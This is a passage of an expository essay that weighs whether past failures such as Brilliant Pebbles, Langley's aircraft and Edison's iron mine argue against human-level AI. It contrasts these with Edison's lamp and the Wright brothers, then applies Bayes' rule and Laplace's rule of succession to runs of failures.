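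- Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.
- The enemy might destroy some of the sensors, computers and communication links, so nobody could predict which parts would still be working.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a real attack.
- The war would end before programmers could correct any mistakes.

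These conditions are especially bad for software. A slightly heavier load on a bridge strains it only slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and trust the results in between. But a program can handle one input correctly and fail completely on a very similar one. Parnas wrote that programs become reliable only because people test them, use them and keep correcting the errors.

He also argued that some proposed remedies would not work. Even a mathematical proof that a program met its specification would not help if nobody could write a specification they trusted. Expert systems would fail because no human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

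This kind of objection is more useful than a list of failures because it identifies what would have to change. The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave a partial answer in December 1985. Its members agreed that software faced firm limits on complexity and reliability. They thought designers could stay within those limits by choosing a system with less central coordination, so that engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would perform.

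Brilliant Pebbles fits that description fairly well. A fault in one pebble would mean one missed missile, whereas a fault in a central computer could lose the whole battle. But thousands of pebbles running the same program could all make the same mistake. The design also did nothing about unknown targets or the impossibility of rehearsing a full attack.

Parnas and the panel were also judging different goals, so a system could easily meet the panel's standard and fail Parnas's. Parnas asked whether the country could trust the defence enough to stop fearing nuclear missiles. The panel wanted early versions to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, but did not expect near-perfect performance.

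Parnas's objection does not apply to most AI systems, because developers can release them, watch them fail and correct them. He said the builders of a missile defence could never do this.

### Three flight tests

Prototypes flew three times, all on suborbital rockets, and none of the flights was meant to hit a target.

On 25 August 1990 an explosive bolt on the rocket's protective cover fired too early. The cover bent and pulled out the radio equipment as it came away, and controllers lost contact 81 seconds into the flight. The fault was in the launch vehicle, not the interceptor. GAO reported a resulting delay of ten months.

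In a test on 17 April 1991, the rocket worked, but the interceptor never detected the rocket's burning upper stage, which it was supposed to find and follow. The interceptor's gyroscopes also failed, which made its manoeuvres much less accurate than planned.

On 22 October 1992, engineers launched a smaller, more advanced prototype meant to come within 10 metres of a target. People on the ground saw pieces falling off the booster after 17 seconds, and safety staff destroyed it at 55 seconds. Investigators blamed a nozzle in the booster's first stage, so the launch vehicle was again at fault.

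All three attempts failed, but only the 1991 flight tested the interceptor. It failed because of bad gyroscopes, which engineers know how to fix, so even that failure is weak evidence against the concept. The programme's supporters had no better evidence for it, since a flight that ends after 55 seconds can't show that an interceptor works.

SDIO nevertheless described the 1991 flight as 90 percent successful. A second GAO report, *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), found that officials had reached this figure by measuring the results against reduced goals. They had never tested the target-tracking software or held the more difficult daytime tests. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994), which summarised GAO's findings, SDIO had not disclosed that it had lowered the goals.

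The best evidence that the hardware worked came after the programme had ended. In January 1994 the Pentagon and NASA launched Clementine, a space probe with cameras and sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles. It took almost 1.8 million pictures of the Moon and completed one orbit without help from the ground. All 23 of the lightweight technologies on board worked properly, according to Baucom, although a computer fault later emptied the fuel tanks and prevented a planned visit to an asteroid. The mission resolved many of the doubts about small, cheap electronics in space. But it did not show that the hardware could intercept a missile, because the Moon is a large target on a known path and Clementine did not have to hit it.

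### Favourable reviews and a changed world

Experts who reviewed the idea in 1989 mostly liked it. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, found no obvious technological "show-stopper", but worried that commercial electronics might not survive nearby nuclear explosions and that the Soviet Union might find effective countermeasures. The Defense Science Board, another advisory group, found no fundamental flaws. An exercise in which one team played the Soviet side found that pebbles faced the same countermeasures as other weapons in space, and no others. In a review he wrote before taking over SDIO, Cooper found no technological roadblocks.

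These reviews are good evidence that the pebbles broke no physical law and needed no new scientific discovery. In that respect Brilliant Pebbles was better placed than the Fifth Generation project, which needed a theory of common sense that nobody had. But reviewers can find no fundamental flaw in a design and it may still fail against a determined enemy.

SDIO estimated the fleet's performance with computer simulations. In March 1992, GAO pointed out that these simulations assumed each pebble would detect, track and destroy missiles as specified, which the programme had yet to demonstrate. An internal team had earlier examined ten such simulations and judged none completely acceptable as a general tool. GAO compared the simulations with a much more mature one for the Boeing 767, which had indicated that a pilot could keep control if a thrust reverser opened in flight. After a 767 crashed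 in Thailand in 1991, wind-tunnel tests showed that this was wrong.

The cost estimates were no firmer. In February 1989 James Abrahamson, SDIO's departing director, wrote that the pebbles could be operating in five years for less than $25 billion. Later that year SDIO and the Air Force estimated that the whole first phase of missile defence, including weapons and sensors on the ground, would cost $55 billion with pebbles and $69 billion with garages. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990) found that optimistic assumptions had made the $69 billion figure at least $5 billion too low. GAO also warned that a decision in 1993 to deploy the system would be premature.

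By then the Soviet Union was breaking up. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards small or accidental attacks, and planners cut the number of pebbles from about 4,000 to about 1,000. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union also banned missile defences in space. In November 1991 Congress called for generous research funding for Brilliant Pebbles but excluded it from the first system the Pentagon was to deploy.

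At a hearing in April 1992, Senator Sam Nunn accused Cooper of spending heavily on pebbles at the expense of the ground-based defence that Congress had asked for. Congress then cut the budget, and in 1993 the new Clinton administration reduced the programme to basic technology research. The Inspector General reported that Congress cut the Pentagon's request for 1994 from $640 million to $35 million, and that this was the main reason for the stop-work order in December 1993. The Pentagon had spent nearly $1.1 billion on the programme in four years. Two companies never flew their own prototypes, which had been due to fly in 1994 and 1995.

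Congress had reasons to end the programme whether or not the interceptors would have worked, so the cancellation is weak evidence about the technology. It is still some evidence, because a string of successful flights would have made the programme harder to cancel. Baucom notes that the October 1992 failure did not help Defense Secretary Richard Cheney, who was threatening a presidential veto to protect the budget, but that failure came from a booster nozzle rather than the interceptor.

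### Golden Dome

Space-based interceptors are official policy again. The executive order behind Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's missile-defence programme, required the Pentagon to develop and deploy them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. In April 2026 the government awarded twelve recipients $3.2 billion for the work.

Some of the obstacles from the 1980s have largely gone. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, told Scientific American that the "killer argument" then was that nobody could launch the thousands of satellites required. Reusable rockets have since made launch far cheaper, and SpaceX alone operates thousands of satellites. An ordinary phone has more computing power than Wood needed. The United States also removed the legal barrier when it left the 1972 treaty in 2002.

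The absentee problem remains. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a system like Golden Dome would cost nearly $1.2 trillion. More than 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 space-based interceptors, which could engage only ten targets at once. That is 780 interceptors and more than $70 billion for each target.

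This ratio is much worse than Wood's ten, mostly because he counted every pebble over a very large country, including those too far from a given missile to reach it. By the formula above, 780 interceptors per target corresponds to a reach of about 450 kilometres, or 650 if the defence sends two interceptors at each missile. Both distances are plausible when a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes and commanders need some of that time to detect the launch and decide what to do.

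Other estimates fall in the same range. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) reports the defence analyst Todd Harrison's estimate of 950 satellites for each enemy missile. The American Physical Society estimates 400 interceptors for a less capable North Korean missile and 1,600 for a more capable one. The formula gives this fourfold increase if the better missile halves the distance an interceptor can cover in time.

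An enemy can therefore undo much of the progress in launch costs by building missiles with faster-burning engines, or by launching more of them together. The eleventh missile would get past the space-based interceptors in the system that the Congressional Budget Office examined. Because the cost of a defense depends on the enemy's missiles, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute by Lewis, Sam Lair and Aaron Stein, first calculates how large an interceptor fleet each adversary's missiles would require, then estimates what it would cost.

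Brilliant Pebbles was premature in some respects, since it needed cheap launch and cheap electronics that arrived later. Those advances have not removed the constraints of orbital mechanics or stopped enemies from adapting. A sceptic who cites the programme against near-term AI would need to find a similar obstacle in AI, such as an opponent who makes the task harder each time engineers make progress. Missile builders have every reason to defeat a missile defence, but nobody is making translation or mathematics harder to stop computers from doing them.

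## What do Edison's lamp and the Wright brothers' aeroplane show?

Persistence can't explain why Edison's lamp and the Wright brothers' aeroplane worked when other efforts didn't. What the inventors could learn each time something broke explains a good deal more. People who cite Edison and the Wrights in reply to a list of failed technologies usually say only that these men failed repeatedly, kept going and succeeded. But Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, also kept going, for more than fifteen years, and his aeroplane fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Edison himself spent most of the 1890s trying to extract iron from poor ore, and lost a fortune.

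### Why the early lamps failed

By 1878 inventors could make light from electricity in two ways. An arc lamp kept a spark going between two pieces of carbon. It gave perhaps 4,000 candlepower, compared with ten or twenty for a gaslight, so it suited streets and lighthouses but was too bright for living rooms. An incandescent lamp sent current through a solid until it glowed. Warren de la Rue had tried a platinum coil in 1840, J. W. Starr of Cincinnati patented a carbon lamp in 1845, and Joseph Swan in England began working with carbonised paper around 1850.

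None of these lamps was both durable and cheap enough for people to buy. Platinum gives useful light only when it is close to melting, so a little too much current destroyed it. Carbon can withstand the heat, but it burns if any oxygen remains in the bulb, and the pumps of the time left plenty of oxygen behind.

Edison visited a workshop with arc lights in September 1878 and decided that he could "subdivide" the light into small lamps for the home. According to Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light*, a history based on his laboratory records, he announced that he would have the problems under control within weeks. Shares in gas companies fell sharply. He planned to fit a platinum lamp with a regulator that would cut the current whenever the metal got too hot. He and his assistants built dozens of regulators, but the lamps flickered, melted or gave too little light.

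The experts who doubted Edison had good reasons. Early in 1879 William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, calculated that adding lamps to a circuit would reduce the light at least in proportion to the square of their number. He called dividing the current among many lamps "an absolute ignis fatuus", meaning a false light that leads travellers into a bog. According to Electricity Forum's *Thomas Edison’s legacy still shines brightly*, other experimenters thought that lighting lower Manhattan would take so much current and copper that the plan was economic folly.

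Preece's result follows from ordinary circuit theory if the lamps have low resistance, as nearly all lamps then did. Suppose n lamps sit side by side on a circuit, each with resistance r. The generator supplies a voltage E, and the generator and the shared wires have a resistance w. Then

power per lamp = E²r / (r + nw)²

Let w be 0.05 ohms. If each lamp has a resistance of 1 ohm, a hundred lamps on the circuit each get only about 3 percent of the power that one lamp would get alone. If each lamp has a resistance of 100 ohms, the figure is about 91 percent. Preece's objection therefore holds for the low-resistance lamps but almost disappears for the high-resistance ones.

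### The case for high resistance

Edison wanted customers to be able to turn each lamp on and off separately, as they did with gas, so he had to wire the lamps in parallel, each with its own connection to the mains. *Conceiving the System*, from the Edison Papers project at Rutgers University, explains how this led him to think about copper.

Power is voltage times current. A lamp that uses 100 watts can draw 1 ampere at 100 volts or 10 amperes at 10 volts. The heat wasted in the supply wire is the square of the current times the wire's resistance. If the wire has a resistance of 0.1 ohms, it wastes

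- 1² × 0.1 = 0.1 watts at 100 volts
- 10² × 0.1 = 10 watts at 10 volts

The same wire wastes a hundred times as much power at the lower voltage. To reduce the waste to its earlier level, the company would need a wire with a hundred times the cross-sectional area, and therefore a hundred times as much copper. Resistance is voltage divided by current, so the higher-voltage lamp has a resistance of 100 ohms and the lower-voltage lamp has a resistance of 1 ohm.

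The date of this insight is uncertain. Edison Papers finds that Edison had matched high-resistance lamps to parallel circuits by November 1877, and that his laboratory understood the savings by November 1878, when his assistant Charles Batchelor remarked that a rival's lamp would need enormous conductors. Either way, Edison had the insight about a year before he had a working lamp. He knew he needed a long, thin thread of some material, so he could reject a thick carbon rod without testing how well it glowed.

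In the short run this made the job harder. Platinum has a low resistance, so the laboratory had to wind it into long, fine spirals, and these broke when they got hot.

### The vacuum and the search for a filament

In January 1879 Edison stopped trying to improve the regulator and studied why platinum wires melted sooner than they should. According to the Edison Papers' *The Platinum Filament Lamp*, he found that the metal absorbed air into its pores as it heated, which weakened it, so he put the wire in a vacuum. His hand pump was too weak, so his staff searched the scientific journals and combined two designs of mercury pump, one that worked quickly and another that reached a higher vacuum. By early October their pumps were much better, and the lamps no longer needed regulators.

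Platinum was still too expensive. Edison wrote to mining districts and American ambassadors in search of a cheap supply, and set four men to extracting it from the sand left over from gold mines, but neither effort succeeded. However, the pumps he had improved for platinum lamps also removed the oxygen that had ruined every carbon lamp, so he could go back to carbon, which other inventors had given up on.

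Batchelor spent two weeks failing to make spirals out of lampblack, a kind of soot. In the early hours of 22 October he tried a straight piece of carbonised cotton thread about 0.013 inches thick. Its resistance was 113 ohms at first and later rose to 140, according to Edison Papers. The thread burned for thirteen and a half hours before the staff turned up the current, and it cracked within about an hour. Invention & Technology found no evidence in the laboratory's records for the popular account of a lamp that burned for forty hours on 21 October.

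Five days later Batchelor carbonised twenty materials, including cork, coconut hair and fishing line. By 16 November the laboratory preferred ordinary cardboard, cut into a horseshoe. Bamboo came much later. A notebook that the Edison Papers published records some of the first bamboo lamps, from July 1880, with filaments cut from the top of a fan. The same page also records rye straw, palmetto leaf and more paper.

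Nobody knows how many trials Edison's lamp took. TIME gives a popular version in which the team tested more than 6,000 materials before it found carbonised bamboo, but it dates the successful lamp to 1879, before the first bamboo filaments. Lamps in the July 1880 notebook are numbered around 1,250, but the staff often tried the same material in more than one lamp. Uncommon Content's *Electric lights in England* (2015), a blog, quotes an Edison Papers newsletter which reports that no one, including Edison, ever counted the experiments. The newsletter puts the number before the bamboo lamp in the hundreds. It also cites an 1884 letter that gives a figure of 2,774, but that figure is for experiments at the lamp factory that had probably begun in October 1881. Edison gave an interviewer a figure of 3,000 in 1890, according to Brandywine Books, but he was counting the theories he had worked through.

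When Edison ran his trials matters more than how many he ran. He had a lamp with the right resistance in October 1879, and most of his documented trials came afterwards, when he was making a working lamp last longer and cost less. His work looked like failure during the year before that, when he was building regulators and platinum spirals. Those earlier trials did not number in the thousands, as far as anyone knows, and their most useful product was a vacuum pump.

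### The several thousand things that won't work

Smithsonian Magazine's *7 Epic Fails Brought to You By the Genius Mind* quotes Edison as saying he had not failed 10,000 times but had found 10,000 ways that would not work. The earliest known source for this remark is about a battery, though people usually attach it to the lamp.

*Edison*, an authorised biography by Dyer and Martin (1910), includes a story from Edison's associate Walter Mallory. Edison had been working for more than five months on a storage battery without lead or acid. When Mallory learned that he had made over nine thousand experiments, he said it was a shame that Edison had no results. Edison answered that he had plenty: "I know several thousand things that won't work." When Mallory returned from a trip a few weeks later, Edison had made more than ten thousand experiments and found the missing piece.

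This is a friend's recollection, years after the event, in a book that Edison's lawyer helped to write, so the exact words and numbers are somewhat doubtful. Edison later put the battery on sale, became dissatisfied, withdrew it and began again. Mallory guessed that the experiments eventually reached fifty thousand.

According to the biography, Edison's laboratory looked for the best mix of nickel hydrate and nickel flake for the battery by filling tubes in the proportions nine to one, eight to two, seven to three and so on. It made three sets of each and ran them all through the same charges and discharges. It picked the three best mixtures from hundreds of results, then varied the quality of the ingredients. A tube that performed badly still helped show which proportions to rule out. Edison said he relied on this sort of trial for chemistry, but had solved his mechanical problems by "hard,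 logical thinking".

### A century of failed flying machines

The Wrights' aeroplane followed more failures than Edison's lamp did, most of them by other people. In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley drew an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion, which is roughly the layout that eventually worked. In the 1840s William Henson and John Stringfellow planned a steam-powered airliner but could not get even a model to fly convincingly. In 1890 Clément Ader's steam aeroplane hopped about 50 metres in France with no real control. Hiram Maxim's machine, which weighed more than three tons, rose off its test track in 1894, broke a guard rail and crashed.

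Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, experimented more cheaply, making about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. He also published a table of his measurements of the lift from curved surfaces. He steered by swinging his body, which gave him little control, and he died in August 1896 after a gust stalled his glider. Wilbur Wright later estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and thought this lack of practice explained much of the slow progress.

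Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, began in 1899 with the problem of control, which had killed Lilienthal. Many designers wanted an aircraft that would stay level by itself, but the Wrights expected a pilot to balance it continually, as a cyclist does. They built a small kite whose wings they could twist with cords, so that one side lifted more than the other and the kite rolled. They tested the idea on the kite before building a glider large enough for a person.

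### The glider that lifted a third of what it should

The glider they took to North Carolina in 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had used the standard formula,

L = k × S × V² × C

where L is lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet, V is the airspeed in miles per hour, and C is a lift coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. For C they used Lilienthal's table. The constant k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that faces a wind of one mile per hour. Engineers had taken it to be 0.005 since the eighteenth century, when John Smeaton published the figure. It is really about 0.0033. Langley had measured a value close to that a decade earlier.

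Using 0.005 instead of 0.0033 for the constant made the predicted lift about 1.5 times what it should have been. That error alone would have left the glider with two-thirds of the predicted lift, but it produced only one-third, so something else must have halved the lift.

That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. A balance inside, made from hacksaw blades and spoke wire, compared the lift of a miniature wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates. Since the wind acted on both, neither its speed nor the value of k affected the comparison. In about two months they tried well over a hundred miniature wings and carefully measured several dozen.

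Lilienthal's table turned out to be fairly accurate for the wing he had tested. The Wrights had applied it to a wing that had a different curve and was much stubbier, 22 feet across and 7 feet from front to back. Long, narrow wings lifted better, so the Wrights gave their next glider wings 32 feet across and 5 feet from front to back, and it flew about as they had calculated.

The Wright brothers made between 700 and 1,000 flights in their glider in the autumn of 1902. In some of them, the glider slid sideways and spun into the sand. The brothers traced this to the fixed tail, replaced it with a movable rudder and connected the rudder to the wing-twisting controls. By the time they added an engine, they had a wing with known lift, a working control system and several hours of combined practice.

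The formula can be checked against the powered machine of 1903, which had 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles per hour with a lift coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives a lift of 0.0033 × 510 × 900 × 0.5, or about 757 pounds. The aeroplane and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds. Smeaton's constant, in place of 0.0033, would have given nearly 1,150 pounds. On 17 December 1903 the first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds, and the fourth covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

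### Langley and the forecasters

Langley had much more money than the Wrights. In 1896 two of his unpiloted steam models each flew more than half a mile, much farther than anyone had managed before. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man, and the Smithsonian added more. The Wrights estimated that they spent less than $1,000.

Langley also had the better engine. It produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds with its cooling water, while the Wrights' engine weighed almost as much and produced 12. Many people had assumed that aviation mainly lacked a light engine, and Langley's failure is decent evidence that they were wrong.

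Langley's assistant Charles Manly, who had never flown a glider, was the pilot. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on the roof of a houseboat launched the machine, and it dropped straight into the river. The crew repaired it and tried again on 8 December. The rear of the machine collapsed during the launch, and Manly nearly drowned. Langley blamed the launching gear, while later engineers have mostly suspected that the frame was too weak. Each attempt lasted a few seconds, which was too short to show who was right or whether Manly could have controlled the machine in the air. Similarly, when the boosters failed early in Brilliant Pebbles tests, those tests could not show whether the interceptor worked.

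Two days after the October crash and ten weeks before the Wrights flew, a New York Times editorial said that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one million to ten million years. The figure came from comparing inventors with the evolution of birds, and was probably a joke at Langley's expense.

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the most respected scientists in the United States, gave careful reasons for his view. In McClure's Magazine in September 1901, he wrote that a useful flying machine might need a new metal or a new force. He argued that doubling every dimension of a machine makes its wing surface four times as large but its weight eight times as great, so a successful model proves little about a machine that can carry a person. This is correct, and Langley might have taken more notice of it, but it only rules out enlarging the same design, so a better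 design could still work. Newcomb also asked how a pilot who depends on speed to stay up could ever stop without being killed, although Lilienthal had already landed about 2,000 times.

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Other versions of the remark give longer periods. He made the prediction after disappointing glider trials, when he had more relevant experience than almost anyone alive, and he was wrong by about 48 years. He thought flight was harder than it was because his figures were wrong, and a few months of wind tunnel tests corrected them.

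Preece and Newcomb made similar mistakes, which are more instructive than the newspaper's. Both calculated correctly for the machines they knew, but treated something an inventor could change as fixed. Because they showed their reasoning, a reader could identify what they had treated as fixed, which in Preece's case was the resistance of the lamp.

### What the persistence consisted of

Edison's carbon filaments cost almost nothing, and his staff could prepare several lamps in a day, even though they had to seal and pump out a bulb for each one. The Wrights glided over soft sand for a few seconds at a time and could repair most damage in a day or two. Langley's two launches were two months apart, and each risked the whole machine and the life of its pilot, Manly. By the end of 1902 the Wrights had made hundreds of times as many trials as Langley would make of his full-sized aircraft, for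 a small fraction of the money.

Cheap trials would not have helped much without measurement. The 1901 glider flew badly, and an inventor who knew only that might have built bigger wings or given up. The Wrights knew that it produced a third of the expected lift, so one of the numbers in the short formula they used to predict lift had to be wrong, and they could test those numbers separately. Edison likewise could have kept adjusting the regulators on his platinum lamps, but he investigated why the wire melted early and found air in the metal.

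The Wright brothers also divided the problem up. They used a kite to test control without a pilot, a wind tunnel to test wings without a glider, and a glider to test piloting without an engine. Langley used models to test lift and power separately, but he built nothing before 1903 that tested a pilot at the controls.

None of this made success certain. Edison lost months looking for platinum that was not there. If his backers had closed the laboratory in September 1879, he would belong on a list of failures. Other inventors may well have measured carefully and got nowhere, but because of selection bias nobody quotes them.

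### Edison's iron mine

In the 1880s, iron and steel mills in the eastern United States were running short of good local ore. The mountains of New Jersey held enormous quantities of poor ore, which was about a quarter iron at best. Edison proposed to grind the rock to powder and drop it past magnets to separate out the iron. He had patented a magnetic separator in 1880, and early in the 1890s he built a huge plant in a village that was named after him. Dyer and Martin describe the plant in detail.

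He was as persistent there as he had ever been. For five years he lived at the plant from Monday to Saturday. He designed a pair of crushing rolls that weighed 130 tons and could break a five-ton boulder in seconds. Furnaces could not use powdered ore, so he ran thousands of experiments and found a binder that would hold it together in small, waterproof cakes. When a Pennsylvania ironworks tried the cakes in January 1897, its furnace produced more iron and burned less fuel.

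By then miners were digging rich, soft ore out of the Mesabi Range in Minnesota at very low cost. The price of ore fell from about $6.50 a ton to $3.50. Edison needed four tons of rock to make one ton of concentrate, so his revenue per ton of rock blasted, crushed, dried and sorted fell from about $1.63 to about 88 cents. He had to close the plant, which had cost more than $2 million, largely his own money.

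Edison had several years' warning before the furnace trial, because the Mesabi Range in Minnesota had shipped its first ore in 1892. He could have stopped spending, even though he could not keep the price of ore from falling. Dyer and Martin are too kind to him when they blame circumstances beyond his control and note that the Minnesota deposits were discovered only a year or two before he finished.

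Edison learned a great deal about crushing and sorting ore from his experiments, and each round made the plant better. But the price of ore in Minnesota decided the outcome, and his experiments gave him no information about that. When he developed the lamp, he had started from the cost of the whole system, including the copper and the competing price of gas, and worked back to the filament. At the mine, he perfected the machinery before finding that customers could buy cheaper ore elsewhere. He had also ignored his own advice. According to Dyer and Martin, he once complained to an assistant that many inventors build things "life-size" and spend all their money before they have experimented enough on a small scale.

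Edison reused the giant rolls in a cement business, which was the fifth largest in the country within five years of starting production. Dyer and Martin had thought that he was at least 25 years ahead of his time in concentrating poor ore with magnets. He was more than 50 years ahead, too early for his investment to benefit, because American companies began doing it on a large scale only in the 1950s, when Minnesota's rich ore was running low.

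If an enthusiast cites Edison's persistence with the lamp, a sceptic can cite his persistence with the mine. Edison brought the same habits to both projects and solved the technical problem in each.

### Kassan's fifty years

Kassan counted aviation's fifty years from its first success but AI's fifty years from the Dartmouth proposal. Counting aviation's years from an earlier date changes the comparison a great deal.

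| Start of the clock | Years until the 1903 flight | Aviation fifty years after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley's fixed-wing design, 1799 | 104 | A glider carries a boy a few yards |
| Aeronautical Society of Great Britain, 1866 | 37 | Fighters and bombers in the First World War |
| Lilienthal's first glides, 1891 | 12 | Jet prototypes |
| The Wrights' first powered flight, 1903 | 0 | Airlines, helicopters and supersonic aircraft |

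The closest match to the Dartmouth proposal is probably the founding of the Aeronautical Society, when scattered enthusiasts became a field with meetings and a journal. Counting from then, aviation took 37 years to reach its first success. AI had gone 50 years without human-level intelligence when Kassan wrote, so it was slower, but not by enough to suggest that the goal was illusory. If the count starts with Cayley instead, AI can look quick. No starting date is clearly right, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

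Kassan also held the two fields to different standards. He called the 1903 flight a "proof-of-concept", though the longest attempt that day covered less than 300 metres. For AI he wanted human-level intelligence, a standard closer to an airliner than to that first aeroplane.

Part of Kassan's point still holds. Some people in AI have described its early programs as its first successes. In 1956 Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved theorems from a famous textbook of logic, and one could call that AI's first flight. If so, Kassan does count from the first success in each case, and AI compares very badly, because fifty years of development had not turned the Logic Theorist into anything like a general reasoner. A defender of AI can deny that it was a first flight, but must then admit that in 2006, after half a century, AI had still not had one.

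Kassan was also right that a real breakthrough in flight led quickly to others. The Wrights flew 24 miles in October 1905, less than two years after their first hops. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic nonstop in 1919. When people call an AI system the equivalent of the Wrights' aeroplane, it is fair to ask whether its successors improve at anything like that rate. The successors to the programs of the 1950s did not. The language models of the 2020s are a much stronger candidate, but there are only a few years of progress so far to compare with aviation's.

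## How much should a run of failures lower the estimated chance of success?

Five failed projects can cut an estimated chance of success from 50 percent to 25 percent or barely change it, depending on how likely the projects were to fail even if the goal was achievable. Kassan's fifty years and Brooks's million person-years aren't enough on their own to determine how much to lower the estimate, because neither writer estimated how likely such a record would be if human-level AI were achievable.

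### Bayes' rule and five failures

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in the form of odds. A probability of 50 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 25 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however dramatic the evidence is.

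Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that some goal is reachable with current methods. If it is reachable, each serious attempt has a 20 percent chance of success. If it isn't, every attempt will fail. (These numbers are invented.) Five teams try independently, and all fail.

- If the goal is reachable, the chance of five failures is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.
- If the goal is not reachable, the chance of five failures is 1.

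The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.33. The odds fall from 1:1 to about 1:3, or from a probability of 50 percent to about 25 percent. That is a substantial drop, but it is far from showing that the goal is out of reach. It would take 14 such failures to bring the probability below 5 percent.

The answer depends on the assumed 20 percent chance of success for each team as much as on the five failures. If we had expected each team to have an even chance, the probability of five failures in a row would have been 3 percent, and our confidence that the goal was reachable should fall to about 3 percent. Failures should trouble people who expected quick success, such as followers of Simon or Minsky, far more than people who always thought the work would take a century.

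People who agree about every project on the list can still disagree about how likely the goal is, because they started from different probabilities. After the same five failures, someone who began at 90 percent should move to 75 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent should move to 3.5 percent.

### When five failures count as fewer

Raising 0.8 to the fifth power is correct only if the attempts were independent. Suppose instead that all five teams used the same method, and that it had a flaw that would make any project using it fail. Once the first team had failed, the other four failures were certain, so they add no information. The five failures then count as a single trial with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and the probability falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

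Most real lists fall between these two cases. If we think it equally likely that the five teams shared a flaw and that they were independent, the chance of five failures is halfway between 0.33 and 0.8, and the probability that the goal is reachable falls to about 36 percent. Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative belong near the shared-flaw end, because they used the same method in the same decade. Adding ten failed expert-system companies to the list would strengthen a sceptic's case only slightly.

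The attempts may also have been premature. Suppose the goal is reachable now, but the five teams lacked something they needed, such as cheap computing. If each team had only a 2 percent chance, the chance that all five would fail is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, and the probability falls only to about 47 percent. The cancellation of Brilliant Pebbles also has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since Congress had other reasons to cancel it.

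The same five failures can therefore leave the estimate at 25, 44 or 47 percent. A sceptic who reports only the number of failures leaves out most of what a reader needs. An enthusiast who uses the 2 percent figure needs a reason for it other than the failures themselves.

### Succeeding soon and succeeding ever

The example so far has covered only present methods, but people may find others later. Suppose that if present methods can't reach the goal, there is an 80 percent chance that someone will eventually find one that can. Suppose also that the next ten years will bring five more independent attempts but no new method, and that each attempt again has a 20 percent chance of success if present methods can reach the goal.

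| | Before the five failures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success within ten years | 34% | 17% |
| Chance of success ever | 90% | 85% |

The failures halve the chance of success within ten years but hardly affect the chance of eventual success. Many arguments about past failures confuse the two. Kassan used the record to call the goal a mirage, which is a claim about eventual success. Brooks used it to say that the goal was a long way off, which the record supports much better. The reply about flight also concerns eventual success.

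The chance that the next attempt will succeed can rise even as the chance of ever succeeding falls. Suppose an inventor has 20 materials to test for a lamp and believes there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of them will work, with each equally likely to be the one. The first test has a 2.5 percent chance of success. After five failures, the chance that any of the 20 will work has dropped from 50 percent to about 43 percent. But that chance is now divided among only 15 materials, so the next test has a nearly 2.9 percent chance of success.

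Edison's remark about the several thousand things that wouldn't work makes good sense in a search like this, where each failure rules out one of a finite number of options. It makes less sense if nobody knows how many options there are, or if each new project repeats the last one.

### The rule of succession

In practice nobody knows whether an attempt has a 20 percent or a 2 percent chance of success. In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, which led to his rule of succession. In his most famous example, the sunrise, Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and counted 1,826,213 sunrises without exception, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

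For a run of failures the derivation is short. If each trial succeeds with chance p, then n trials all fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of that expression over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). The average chance that n + m trials all fail is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that m further trials will fail, once n have failed already:

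chance that the next m trials all fail = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With m = 1, the next trial fails with chance (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it succeeds with chance 1/(n + 2).

If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a failed trial, there had been 70 failures by 2026. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/72, or about 1.4 percent. The chance that the next ten years all fail is 71/81, which leaves about a 12 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years. A sceptic may find this surprisingly high after seventy years of failure.

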